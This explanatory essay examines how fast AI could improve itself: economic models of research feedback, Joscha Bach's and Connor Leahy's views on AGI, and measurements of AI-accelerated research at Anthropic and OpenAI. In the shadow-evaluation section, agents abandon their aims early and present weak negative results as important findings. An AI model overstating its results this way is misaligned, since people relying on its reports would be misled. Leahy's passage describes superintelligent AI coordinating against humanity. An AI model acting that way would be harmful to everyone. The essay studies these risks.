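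Several of these assumptions favour rapid progress. The model leaves out the need for experiments, has new software take effect with no training time, and keeps *r* constant however good the software gets. The fixed stock of chips favours slower progress, since companies would buy more. It is less clear whether research effort rises exactly in proportion to *A*. Developers can use an efficiency gain to run more copies of a model or to train a cleverer one, and nobody knows how many average researchers it takes to match a brilliant one.

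### How large is *r*?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), a group of economists and METR researchers, show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that *r* can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input, provided that both rates are steady. Research input here includes staff, experiments and the computing power for running AI researchers. If input doubles every year and efficiency quadruples, *r* is 2.

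Their own calculation assumes that research input and efficiency both triple each year, which gives an *r* of 1, the boundary between slowing down and speeding up. But the published estimates of efficiency growth they collect range from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 10 per year. The table shows what each estimate would imply if research input tripled every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
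|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 |

The estimates differ partly because only some count improvements made after initial training, such as better reinforcement learning. The growth of research input is also uncertain. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown by a factor of two to three a year, and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. If input only doubled each year while efficiency tripled, *r* would be about 1.6. Input may have grown much faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency growth did not speed up to match, *r*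 is lower now than in the older data.

An earlier paper, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), estimated *r* separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It found a considerable chance that *r* was above 1 in these fields, but the ranges also included values below 1, and the data on research inputs and outputs were poor. The available estimates therefore do not establish whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down.

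AI doesn't do all the research yet, so Cunningham and colleagues also work out what it would take for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. The product of three quantities must exceed 1: *r*, how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to software efficiency. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has come with a gain of about 6.5 points, and they assume that the same proportional increase in software efficiency has the same effect. If *r* is 1, each additional point must raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

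They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers that very likely overstates the effect. They conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining but that the effect of each point is probably growing. This conclusion depends on *r*, because the 15% threshold falls to about 7% if *r* is 2.1 and rises to about 18% if *r* is 0.8. So even a much better measurement of how much AI helps researchers would not show whether the loop is strong enough without a more precise estimate of *r*.

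### What could slow it down?

The need for experiments would slow progress, because many promising ideas for improving a model fail when tested, and testing them takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to final training runs, and nearly all the rest to experiments. A million AI systems doing research would have to share the same chips for their experiments, and would also need some of those chips to run on. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, which shortens the wait, but it doesn't help if experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

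Software improvements might have to wait for more computing power, because some work well only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that methods for initial training had improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a formula that multiplies training compute by either software quality or training compute, whichever is smaller, to give capability. With training compute at 100, raising software quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. If real progress is even partly like this, a burst of new ideas would not have its full effect until companies built more data centres.

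Training time also limits the pace, because when a model must be trained before it can help design its successor, each round takes at least as long as the training run. At *r* = 2, the fourth doubling in the simple model takes 2.1 months. If a full training run lasted three months, that doubling would be over before any model trained with the new methods was ready to use. Developers could choose shorter runs and accept weaker models, and some improvements, such as a better harness or a more efficient way of running a finished model, take effect without retraining.

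Ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. In fields from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. The simple model accounts for this through *r* but holds *r* constant, while some kinds of improvement have a definite limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical speed, research can at most double the program's speed on that chip. AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. If two steps each use half of the computing and AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt, and they think growth spurts are likely because AI will most easily improve the parts where it can check results with little effort.

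Limited data could also slow progress, although researchers disagree about how much. Some think most apparent progress in algorithms has come from better data. Filtering poor text out of a training set helps a great deal once, but developers cannot repeat the gain. Others argue that better algorithms mostly let a model learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage matters less. AI can write practice problems with answers that a program can check, but it can do much less to supply data for messy work such as running a café.

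The supply of chips and electricity limits how fast AI can improve wherever improvement needs more hardware. Since 2010, the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so nobody has seen how fast software improves without rapid growth in computing power. Factories, power stations and data centres take years to build, and local opposition can stop them. In the United States, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

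AI might also ease this constraint. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its software, chip technology, and chip production. Software changes can be distributed by download, but better chip designs have to be manufactured and faster production needs more factories, so the two hardware loops take longer to have an effect. An acceleration driven by software alone could begin within a few months, but it might run out before new hardware arrived to sustain it.

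### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

Economists study this question by asking how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computing power for experiments matter equally at first, and AI then multiplies research labour by 1,000 while computing power stays the same. The effect on total research effort depends almost entirely on how far labour can substitute for experiments.

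| How well labour replaces experiments | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | 500 times |
| Moderately (elasticity of substitution of 1) | 32 times |
| Poorly (elasticity of 0.5) | 2 times |
| Not at all | None |

The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly the mix of inputs, here research labour and experiments, changes when their relative price does. If AI labour grows 1,000-fold while the number of experiments stays fixed, an elasticity of 1 with equal weight on each input means that research effort grows by the square root of 1,000, or about 32-fold. Further growth in labour would keep raising research effort without limit, although more slowly than labour itself grows. Below 1 there is a ceiling, because researchers eventually run out of useful things to do without another experiment. How well labour can replace experiments depends on how far researchers can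 get by designing smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early or predicting more results from theory.

With limited substitution, progress also needs a higher *r* to accelerate. If research effort grows only with the square root of AI labour, the exponent in the simple model changes from 1 − 1/*r* to ½ − 1/*r*, so progress speeds up only if *r* is above 2. Most of the estimates above would then imply a slowdown. If the elasticity is below 1, the acceleration must eventually stop whatever the value of *r*, unless computing power increases.

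In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, since a company should use more of whichever has become cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues report that the results were inconclusive. Better data would not remove every difficulty, because no laboratory has ever had a thousand times more researchers with the same chips. A laboratory could randomly assign researchers and computing power to its teams and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

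Recent models of AI progress also include the effect of revenue. If better AI earns more, companies can buy more chips and data, which improves AI further. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek published a general method in 2026 for combining such loops. Cunningham and colleagues apply it and find that loops that are each too weak to cause an acceleration can cause one together. In an example with invented numbers, the software loop has a strength of 0.6, spending on training compute and data adds 0.25, and spending on experiments and on running AI researchers adds 0.2. The total is 1.05, just enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

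These economic models weaken the argument that scarce chips must prevent an intelligence explosion, because the supply of chips can grow. But the models don't imply that an explosion would be sudden. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still fund most of their spending and could lose confidence. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The feedback loop through the wider economy therefore seems weak so far, even if the one inside AI companies is getting stronger.

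### The last few per cent of the work

AI research will probably not be automated all at once, so the period of partial automation matters too. If a project takes people 100 days and AI does 80 days' worth of the work instantly, 20 days remain, and the project finishes five times as fast. In general, by Amdahl's law, if AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the project finishes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast.

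| Share of the work AI does | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The last steps in automating research make by far the largest difference to its speed. If AI took over one percentage point of the work each month, research would be twice as fast after 50 months, 5 times as fast after 80, 20 times after 95 and 100 times after 99. AI would improve at a steady rate throughout, but research would speed up more each month because each point would be a larger share of the remaining work.

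The feedback could make the rise even steeper, because faster research would bring the next level of automation sooner. But the figures in the table are upper limits because they assume that AI does its share instantly. If it worked ten times as fast as people, research would speed up only 6.9 times at 95% automation and 9.2 times at 99%. Some of the remaining work may also be impossible to automate. If waiting for experiments took up a fifth of the project's time, even the most capable AI could make the project at most five times as fast without more chips or smaller experiments. People may also spend more time than before checking the AI's work.

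This calculation helps explain why Yudkowsky and Christiano could each be partly right. Weaker systems might take over research tasks for years and give plenty of warning, as Christiano expects. But a single missing ability could still matter greatly near the end. If AI did everything except choose which experiments to run, and that choice was 5% of the work, research could be up to 20 times as fast as before. If AI could also do four fifths of the choosing, the limit would rise to 100 times, though the change might look minor in a list of its abilities.

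The 80%, 95% and 99% levels don't correspond to AGI, because the share refers only to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, mainly in programming and other tasks whose results can be checked quickly, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. But it might broaden. They suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores could find a way for models to learn from few examples and update their weights during use, which would give agents much of the continual learning they now lack.

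## What has Joscha Bach argued, and what do his critics reply?

Joscha Bach, a German cognitive scientist, thinks people could build intelligent machines only because they are highly intelligent as a species. If he is right, a single human is a poor standard for AGI, and the system that improves itself may be a network of people and machines rather than the single machine Good imagined, which would design a better one.

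Bach studied computer science, philosophy and psychology because he found that no single field explained the mind. The Jim Rutt Show's *Joscha Bach on Minds, Machines & Magic* introduces him as a former research scientist at MIT and Harvard who wrote a book about Psi, a design for an artificial mind with motives of its own. He discussed AGI in a June 2023 debate with the AI safety researcher Connor Leahy, in a longer interview soon afterwards, and on the podcast Manifold in 2024, all before programmers began to rely on agents in late 2025. He often thinks aloud in these conversations, so some of the claims below are suspicions rather than settled theory.

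### General intelligence as a property of civilisation

In the debate, Bach argued that general intelligence emerges from civilisation and that biological limits prevent people from reaching a high level of it alone, according to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy* (2023). In an earlier talk, "Ghosts in the Machine", he called intelligence the ability to make models and similarly said that civilisations are more intelligent than individuals, though individuals are often more intelligent than groups and whole generations, according to El Espectador.

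With that qualification, more people does not always mean more intelligence. A committee can be less intelligent than its best member. A civilisation, unlike a committee, has a stock of models that people have tested and handed down. An engineer who designs a bridge uses calculus, tables of the strength of steel, and software, none of which she could have produced from scratch in one lifetime. Similarly, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2019), in *Communal Intelligence*, credits human success more to communal intelligence, which language makes possible, than to individual intelligence.

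Bach also thinks a single mind is already a kind of collective. On Manifold he compared the brain to a dark room full of puppies that bark at one another. The barks mean nothing at first, but puppies that respond in useful ways get fed, and a shared language gradually spreads, though no puppy knows what the whole room is doing. Bach sees something similar among people. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, he describes a stage of development in which people absorb their opinions from a "group mind" and act a little like a hive. But he does not think humanity as a whole is a well-organised mind. In the debate he compared civilisation to "an irresponsible child" that does not look after its own survival.

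Bach's claim is partly about facts and partly about words. People clearly depend on inherited knowledge, but a dog that grows up in the same city as an engineer never learns calculus, so each human must contribute an ability that civilisation cannot supply. Bach seems to accept this, since he told Manifold that people differ in "raw firepower", which determines how much they can keep in mind and how well they draw conclusions. Whether "general intelligence" means this individual ability or what millions of people achieve with it is a choice about language.

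### What this would mean for AGI

If only civilisations have a high level of general intelligence, an AI that matches one person falls well short of what the word AGI suggests. Chen and colleagues could be right that language models are as generally intelligent as an individual, but the models might still be far from able to do what humanity does. Bach stated the higher standard in *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, The Inside View's interview that followed the debate, when he said that to teach rocks to think, "you need to be at least as smart as we are as a ...".

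His view also makes it look odd to compare a model with a person. A language model learns from text written by a large part of civilisation, so its knowledge is collective. It knows more law and chemistry than any individual, but it can add less to that knowledge because it lacks the lasting learning that let individuals build it up.

The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. People, chip factories, published research and software already form a network that improves AI, and agents are now part of it. Nobody could name the day such a network began to improve itself.

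According to an essay from the Foresight Institute, a machine as capable as one human adds one researcher's effort, so progress will speed up significantly only when there are as many such machines as human AI researchers. If there were 10,000 researchers, the first machine would increase their number by 0.01%.

This is a good argument against expecting an explosion from one human-level machine, but it gives little indication of how long the delay would be, because software is easy to copy. If each artificial researcher needed ten chips, a company with 100,000 chips could run 10,000 researchers as soon as it had built the first. According to the essay, a machine built for research also need not resemble a human mind. It could have only the problem-solving parts, with people deciding what it works on, which is a fair description of a coding agent.

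So the collective nature of intelligence does not by itself make progress slow or fast. AI can read most of what civilisation has written, which saves it centuries of rediscovery. But the network also includes experiments and factories, and AI still has to wait for those, as in the economic models of feedback.

### Are language models enough?

Bach has leaned in different directions on this question and has never claimed to know the answer. In an interview with The Inside View, he suggested that existing language models might be enough if combined, for example as 100 modules that each act as a brain area. Alternatively, he said, a model might be able to write the code for whatever was still missing, though he added, "Who knows?"

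On Manifold a year later, he said he expected AGI to use a different algorithm from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Under the scaling hypothesis, developers would reach AGI by adding data and computing power, which would improve models predictably but slowly. For most of AI's history, he said, researchers had instead looked for a "master algorithm" that would improve its own way of learning once implemented. He suspects that such an algorithm exists, because people need far less data than language models do. He also doubts that reading more makes people much better at thinking, although it gives them more to think with.

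He then gave the opposing argument, that nobody has proved transformers insufficient and researchers know of no built-in limit on what such networks can represent. There is also some evidence for what he calls the universality hypothesis, because the AI researcher Chris Olah and his colleagues found that image-recognition networks with different designs learn to detect many of the same features. If this holds generally, a model with enough data on human behaviour would have to develop an internal structure similar to the one that produces the behaviour in people. A transformer might then learn the missing principle without anyone having to invent it.

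Extending the hypothesis from visual features to intelligence as a whole is a large step. Two programs can give the same answers for different reasons. A program that has memorised the times tables up to 12 and one that can multiply will agree on 7 × 8, but only the second can work out 13 × 17. Similarly, a model could imitate people on everything in its training data and still fail at an unfamiliar trade. The hypothesis is more plausible if the data are so varied that memorising them is harder than learning the method behind them.

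Unlike LeCun, Bach does not rule language models out, but he did have a commercial interest in alternatives. In 2024 he worked on strategy for Liquid AI, which builds networks from differential equations so that they can run on much smaller hardware. He says these networks do not learn anything that others cannot, so they are more efficient but are not the master algorithm he has in mind.

### What Bach says about speed

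In the debate, Bach said AGI would very likely arrive within people's lifetimes and "quite possibly very soon". But when Manifold's host, the physicist Steve Hsu, asked for his timeline, Bach replied that he had never really had one, because he could not put dates on something people do not yet know how to do. He told The Inside View that he sees many possible futures, not a single path, because people have yet to make many of the decisions that will determine which one happens.

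Bach did name one threshold in that interview, the point at which AI is better at AI research than people are. He said that someone who wanted to prevent AGI would have to worry about that point. This is a tipping point in Good's sense, and it does not depend on whether the AI can run a café. Bach did not say how fast progress would be afterwards, only that AI research was still too slow for his taste and had not reached a plateau.

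Bach's suspicion about a master algorithm is relevant to whether progress could jump. If someone found a method that needed a thousandth of the data and computing power that transformers need, the data centres built for transformers would be far larger than it required, and the first big training run might bring many years of progress at once. Bach himself made the more modest point that architectures which use fewer resources might be more dangerous than language models.

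### Leahy's replies

Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a research group known for its openly available language models, and led the AI safety company Conjecture until 2026, according to the Modern CTO Podcast. He agrees with much of what Bach says about civilisation. In the debate he said people underestimate how much intelligence lies outside the brain, in social networks, tools and culture. He disagrees with Bach about what will happen when AI becomes part of civilisation.

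In one of his replies, Leahy accepts that AI's capabilities have limits, but thinks AI is unlikely to reach them before it endangers humanity. Even a modestly superhuman system could upset the existing order if its goals conflicted with people's. AI might therefore become dangerous early in a takeoff, however long the rest of it lasted, which makes the eventual speed of progress less important. This is a sound objection to taking comfort in a slow takeoff, but it depends on what "modestly superhuman" means, because an AI slightly better than the best hacker is a greater threat than one slightly better than the best translator.

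Leahy also denies that a world with many AIs would be safer than one with a single dominant system. He expects that superintelligent systems could coordinate against humanity because they would be more coherent than people. Copies of one model share the same training and can exchange text in seconds, which helps them coordinate, but the AI Village's poor results show that these advantages do not guarantee coordination. The agents there were far from superintelligent, so their record is better evidence about current agents than about the systems Leahy fears.

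Bach and Leahy also disagree about whether people can influence the pace of AI progress. Bach considers global control of AI unrealistic and expects progress to continue whatever regulators do. Leahy thinks people have more control and could build AGI safely with enough time and effort. If Leahy is right, forecasting takeoff speed requires predicting, in part, what governments and companies will choose to do.

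### AGI as a society of agents

Several researchers at Google have developed ideas close to Bach's. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect an intelligence explosion, but a social one. They call the traditional picture of the singularity, in which a single enormous mind improves itself until it is godlike, "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They compare AI with earlier major transitions in evolution, in which units that had lived separately combined into larger wholes, as cells did in the first animals.

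*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper from Google DeepMind, gives a reason why a society of agents might learn what a single model could not. A model that trains on its own output tends to lose whatever is rare in that output. For example, suppose one proof in a hundred uses an unusual technique, and a model writes 100 proofs to train its successor. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them uses the technique, which leaves the successor with no examples of it. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a rare behaviour only if the model sometimes tries it. The paper proposes that many interacting agents could keep producing new data. If one agent learns to bluff in a negotiation, the others have to learn to detect bluffs, and the first then faces a problem that was not in any agent's training data.

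This could ease the shortage of good training data, at least where something outside the group determines who is right.

Bullard (2025) points out in *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* that definitions of AGI usually describe an individual system. Bullard, a research scientist at DeepMind, studies "coalitional skill games", which model how to group AI systems with different skills for tasks that none of them could do alone. A team might then pass a test of AGI that each of its members fails. How well this works depends on the missing skill. A programmer who cannot draw can ask a colleague to do the drawings, but one who forgets every conversation cannot easily rely on a colleague's memory, because he would not know what to ask.

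Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (2026) keeps human-level ability as the standard for AGI and treats development beyond it as a continuum. According to Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, Legg, Hutter and their twelve co-authors define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and expect it to come from a series of breakthroughs instead of one explosive leap. Mentat adds that a coordinated group of human-level agents could meet this definition. Someone who followed Bach and reserved "general intelligence" for civilisations might say that the same group was only approaching AGI.

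### Which of these claims can be tested?

Researchers could test whether a society of agents is more than the sum of its members by giving a group and a single agent the same computing budget. They would have to allow the single agent repeated attempts, since these raise the success rate without any cooperation. If 100 agents working together did no better than the best of 100 separate attempts, cooperation would have added nothing. The AI Village has not made this comparison, so its poor results do not settle the question.

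Bach's suspicion that AGI needs a new algorithm is harder to test, because whenever today's models fail, the reason may be that they are still too small. He would be wrong if a system based on transformers met a definition of AGI that he accepted. On Manifold he proposed a suitable test, that an AGI should be able to explain how AGI works. Engineers could check the explanation by building a system from it. No individual human has passed this test, which fits his view that people are less intelligent alone than together. But an AI that passed it could probably also help design its successor, so a pass would come too late to serve as a warning.

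Another of his remarks shows why such predictions need exact terms. In 2023 he told The Inside View that self-driving cars would probably have to be AGI "in some sense" to work 99.99% of the time. Waymo's taxis now carry passengers without being AGI by any common definition. The prediction looks wrong, but he did not specify whether he meant 99.99% of trips, miles or difficult situations, and whether he was wrong could depend on which he meant.

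If a network of people and machines is what improves AI, research should slow down when either part is missing. A laboratory could test this by taking agents away from randomly chosen teams for a month and comparing their progress with the other teams'. It could also let agents run some projects without people and see how far they get.

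## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Taking agents away from randomly chosen teams would show fairly directly how much they speed up research. Without such an experiment, people have to rely on other figures, and they often confuse four different quantities:

| Quantity | Recent figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | More than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its shared codebase | Anthropic |
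| Share of research work that AI leads | 26% at Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic |
| Speed-up of individual workers | About 12 times in October 2026 | Anthropic's staff, by their own estimate |
| Acceleration of AI progress | About 1.9 times at Anthropic since October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's data |

Only the last of these is about how fast AI is improving, and it is much the hardest to measure.

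### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI starts to write 90% of it almost instantly. The same work now takes about 29 hours, so she gets 37% more done in a week. But her laboratory has no extra chips for experiments. If its research output depends equally on people's work and on experiments, output rises by only 17% (the square root of 1.37). Suppose also that half of the improvement in the laboratory's models comes from research and half from larger training runs, which grow at the same pace as before. The models then improve less than 9% faster.

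The example leaves out the time people need to check the AI's work. Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic describes this as a case of Amdahl's law.

People also write more code when it takes less effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, notes that if engineers' other work were a strict bottleneck, those who had spent half their time coding could at most double their output of code. Under that assumption, an eightfold rise would mean that coding had taken at least seven eighths of their time. It is more likely that engineers now write code they would not have bothered with before, which is probably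 less valuable on average. One commenter on Kwa's post wrote that faster coding let them test more product ideas at lower cost, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads is more relevant, and its rise within six months is striking. But it measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research gets done. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast, and it would be no faster if nobody had been waiting for the results of those tasks. Anthropic also made these ratings itself.

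### OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not include a success rate, so it is unclear how often a system can fail and still qualify.

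By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the human staff's working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach still adds a workday to the total.

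OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of research work. In January, most of it was code. By August, agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring many more training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. People set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

Agents often needed help with longer tasks. Over the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. If this was still true in October, when agents succeeded at 35% of tasks of this length, they completed fewer than one in five without help. This fits Naam's low estimate of how long a task OpenAI's agents can do reliably. OpenAI's figures are less certain because it used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded.

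Some evidence does suggest that agents remove real delays. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI had many more chips than a year earlier. OpenAI does not expect research as a whole to speed up as much as these figures might suggest.

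### Can workers judge their own speed-up?

In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by October staff in informal Slack polls put the figure at about 12 times for the company's most capable internal model, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Technical workers METR surveyed this year gave much lower estimates, of 1.4 to 2 times.

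Skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds up their work at all. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on large software projects they had contributed to for years, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made their tasks take 19% longer. Even afterwards, they believed it had made them 20% faster. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial is not evidence that today's agents slow anyone down.

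METR (2026) cited this problem in its May review of an Anthropic risk report. It concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, and also criticised its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR considered the October polls very weak evidence too, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual workers does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

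### Agents given unpublished research questions

Outsiders can test more directly whether agents can do research alone. Most of these tests use tasks that a program can score, such as training a small language model as fast as possible, and agents have beaten human experts at several of them. Other groups have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance is a noisy measure. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

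In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the findings. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for data in tables. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, additional money for chips, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

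Both agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers were clear rejections, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers did best on originality, with grades of 3 and 2 out of 4. The agents understood the questions and proposed approaches much like those of the human researchers. But they rejected these ideas after testing them on small or artificial data sets, and presented the negative results as important findings.

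Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They spent less than half of their model budget, although their instructions encouraged them to use all of it. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the same failures occurred.

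Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two of the study's leading members, Kapoor and Narayanan, had already argued that AGI is not a milestone, but the team also included staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and published its materials for one of the papers. The grades were so low that a modest bias would not change the result. A more important limitation is that both models are older than the ones Anthropic was using internally by October.

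The experiment tested whether an agent could replace a research team, not whether it could help one. The agents lacked the judgement to recognise a dead end or a weak result, but a human researcher working with them can supply that judgement. Agents could therefore do poorly on this test and still greatly speed up research.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The 1.9-fold figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the best evidence on the acceleration of progress itself. METR had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Allowing for other sources of error, METR thinks the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold.

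METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae, though it considers this figure very uncertain. If the figure is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that the acceleration was not caused by Anthropic expanding its training runs more quickly than before.

That is a large effect. If half of Anthropic's progress came from larger training runs, as in the researcher example, its research would have had to become 2.8 times as productive to make progress 1.9 times as fast. In that example, even instant coding would have let the researcher do only 1.4 times as much. So unless coding took up most of the work, AI must have helped with much else. Staff told METR that AI mainly helps people and makes few contributions entirely by itself. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development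 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

Anthropic's index may exaggerate the improvement in general ability because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. And part of the gain may come from Anthropic catching up with competitors, so AI progress as a whole may not have sped up as much.

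Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR's own researchers disagreed about how to interpret some of the data. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR does not accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR has also publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence before, so there is some reason to trust its judgement. But the report does not show which parts of research have sped up.

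### Has AI doubled the pace?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. Within three months, the company went from thinking it had not reached this threshold to declaring that it had:

| Date (2026) | Source of the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Research is significantly faster with AI, but probably not twice as fast |
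| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Progress is at least 1.5 times as fast |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times as fast |
| November 5 | METR | 1.9 times as fast |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, but the judgement is uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing | Anthropic has met the threshold |

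The August estimate comes from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the September one from Zvi, and the last two from Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). These estimates do not all measure the same thing. The risk report compares the speed of research with what it would be without AI, while METR's 1.9 compares current progress with past progress and includes causes other than AI. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR had results from unreleased Anthropic models, not because research sped up within a few weeks.

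Anthropic based its November 10 decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects of future models, rather than on what current ones have done. Zinner points out that this is compatible with the statement about Mythos 5.2, which concerns a single model. The declaration is therefore a forecast, so it isn't separate evidence that AI has already doubled the pace.

Acting on a forecast makes sense for a safety threshold, because a change of pace takes months to show up in the data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes herself as a reader of the report on Anthropic, thinks the company has crossed it. If so, Anthropic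 recognised the crossing some months late, even with full access to its own data.

### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

Progress can become twice as fast without continuing to speed up. METR's finding does not show that the acceleration would continue without more staff or chips, because Anthropic kept expanding its training runs, though not at an increasing rate.

Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration at a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their estimate of the actual gain, about 9%, comes from a short calculation:

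1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. There was no conclusive evidence at the time that AI made engineers faster, so they take the speed-up to have been zero.
2. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
3. For the speed-up by then, they use the fourfold gain from Anthropic's April survey.
4. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a gain of about 9% per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4.

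Staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive over those 16 points to reach 15% per point. The survey figure is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion because the true gain would be even further below the threshold.

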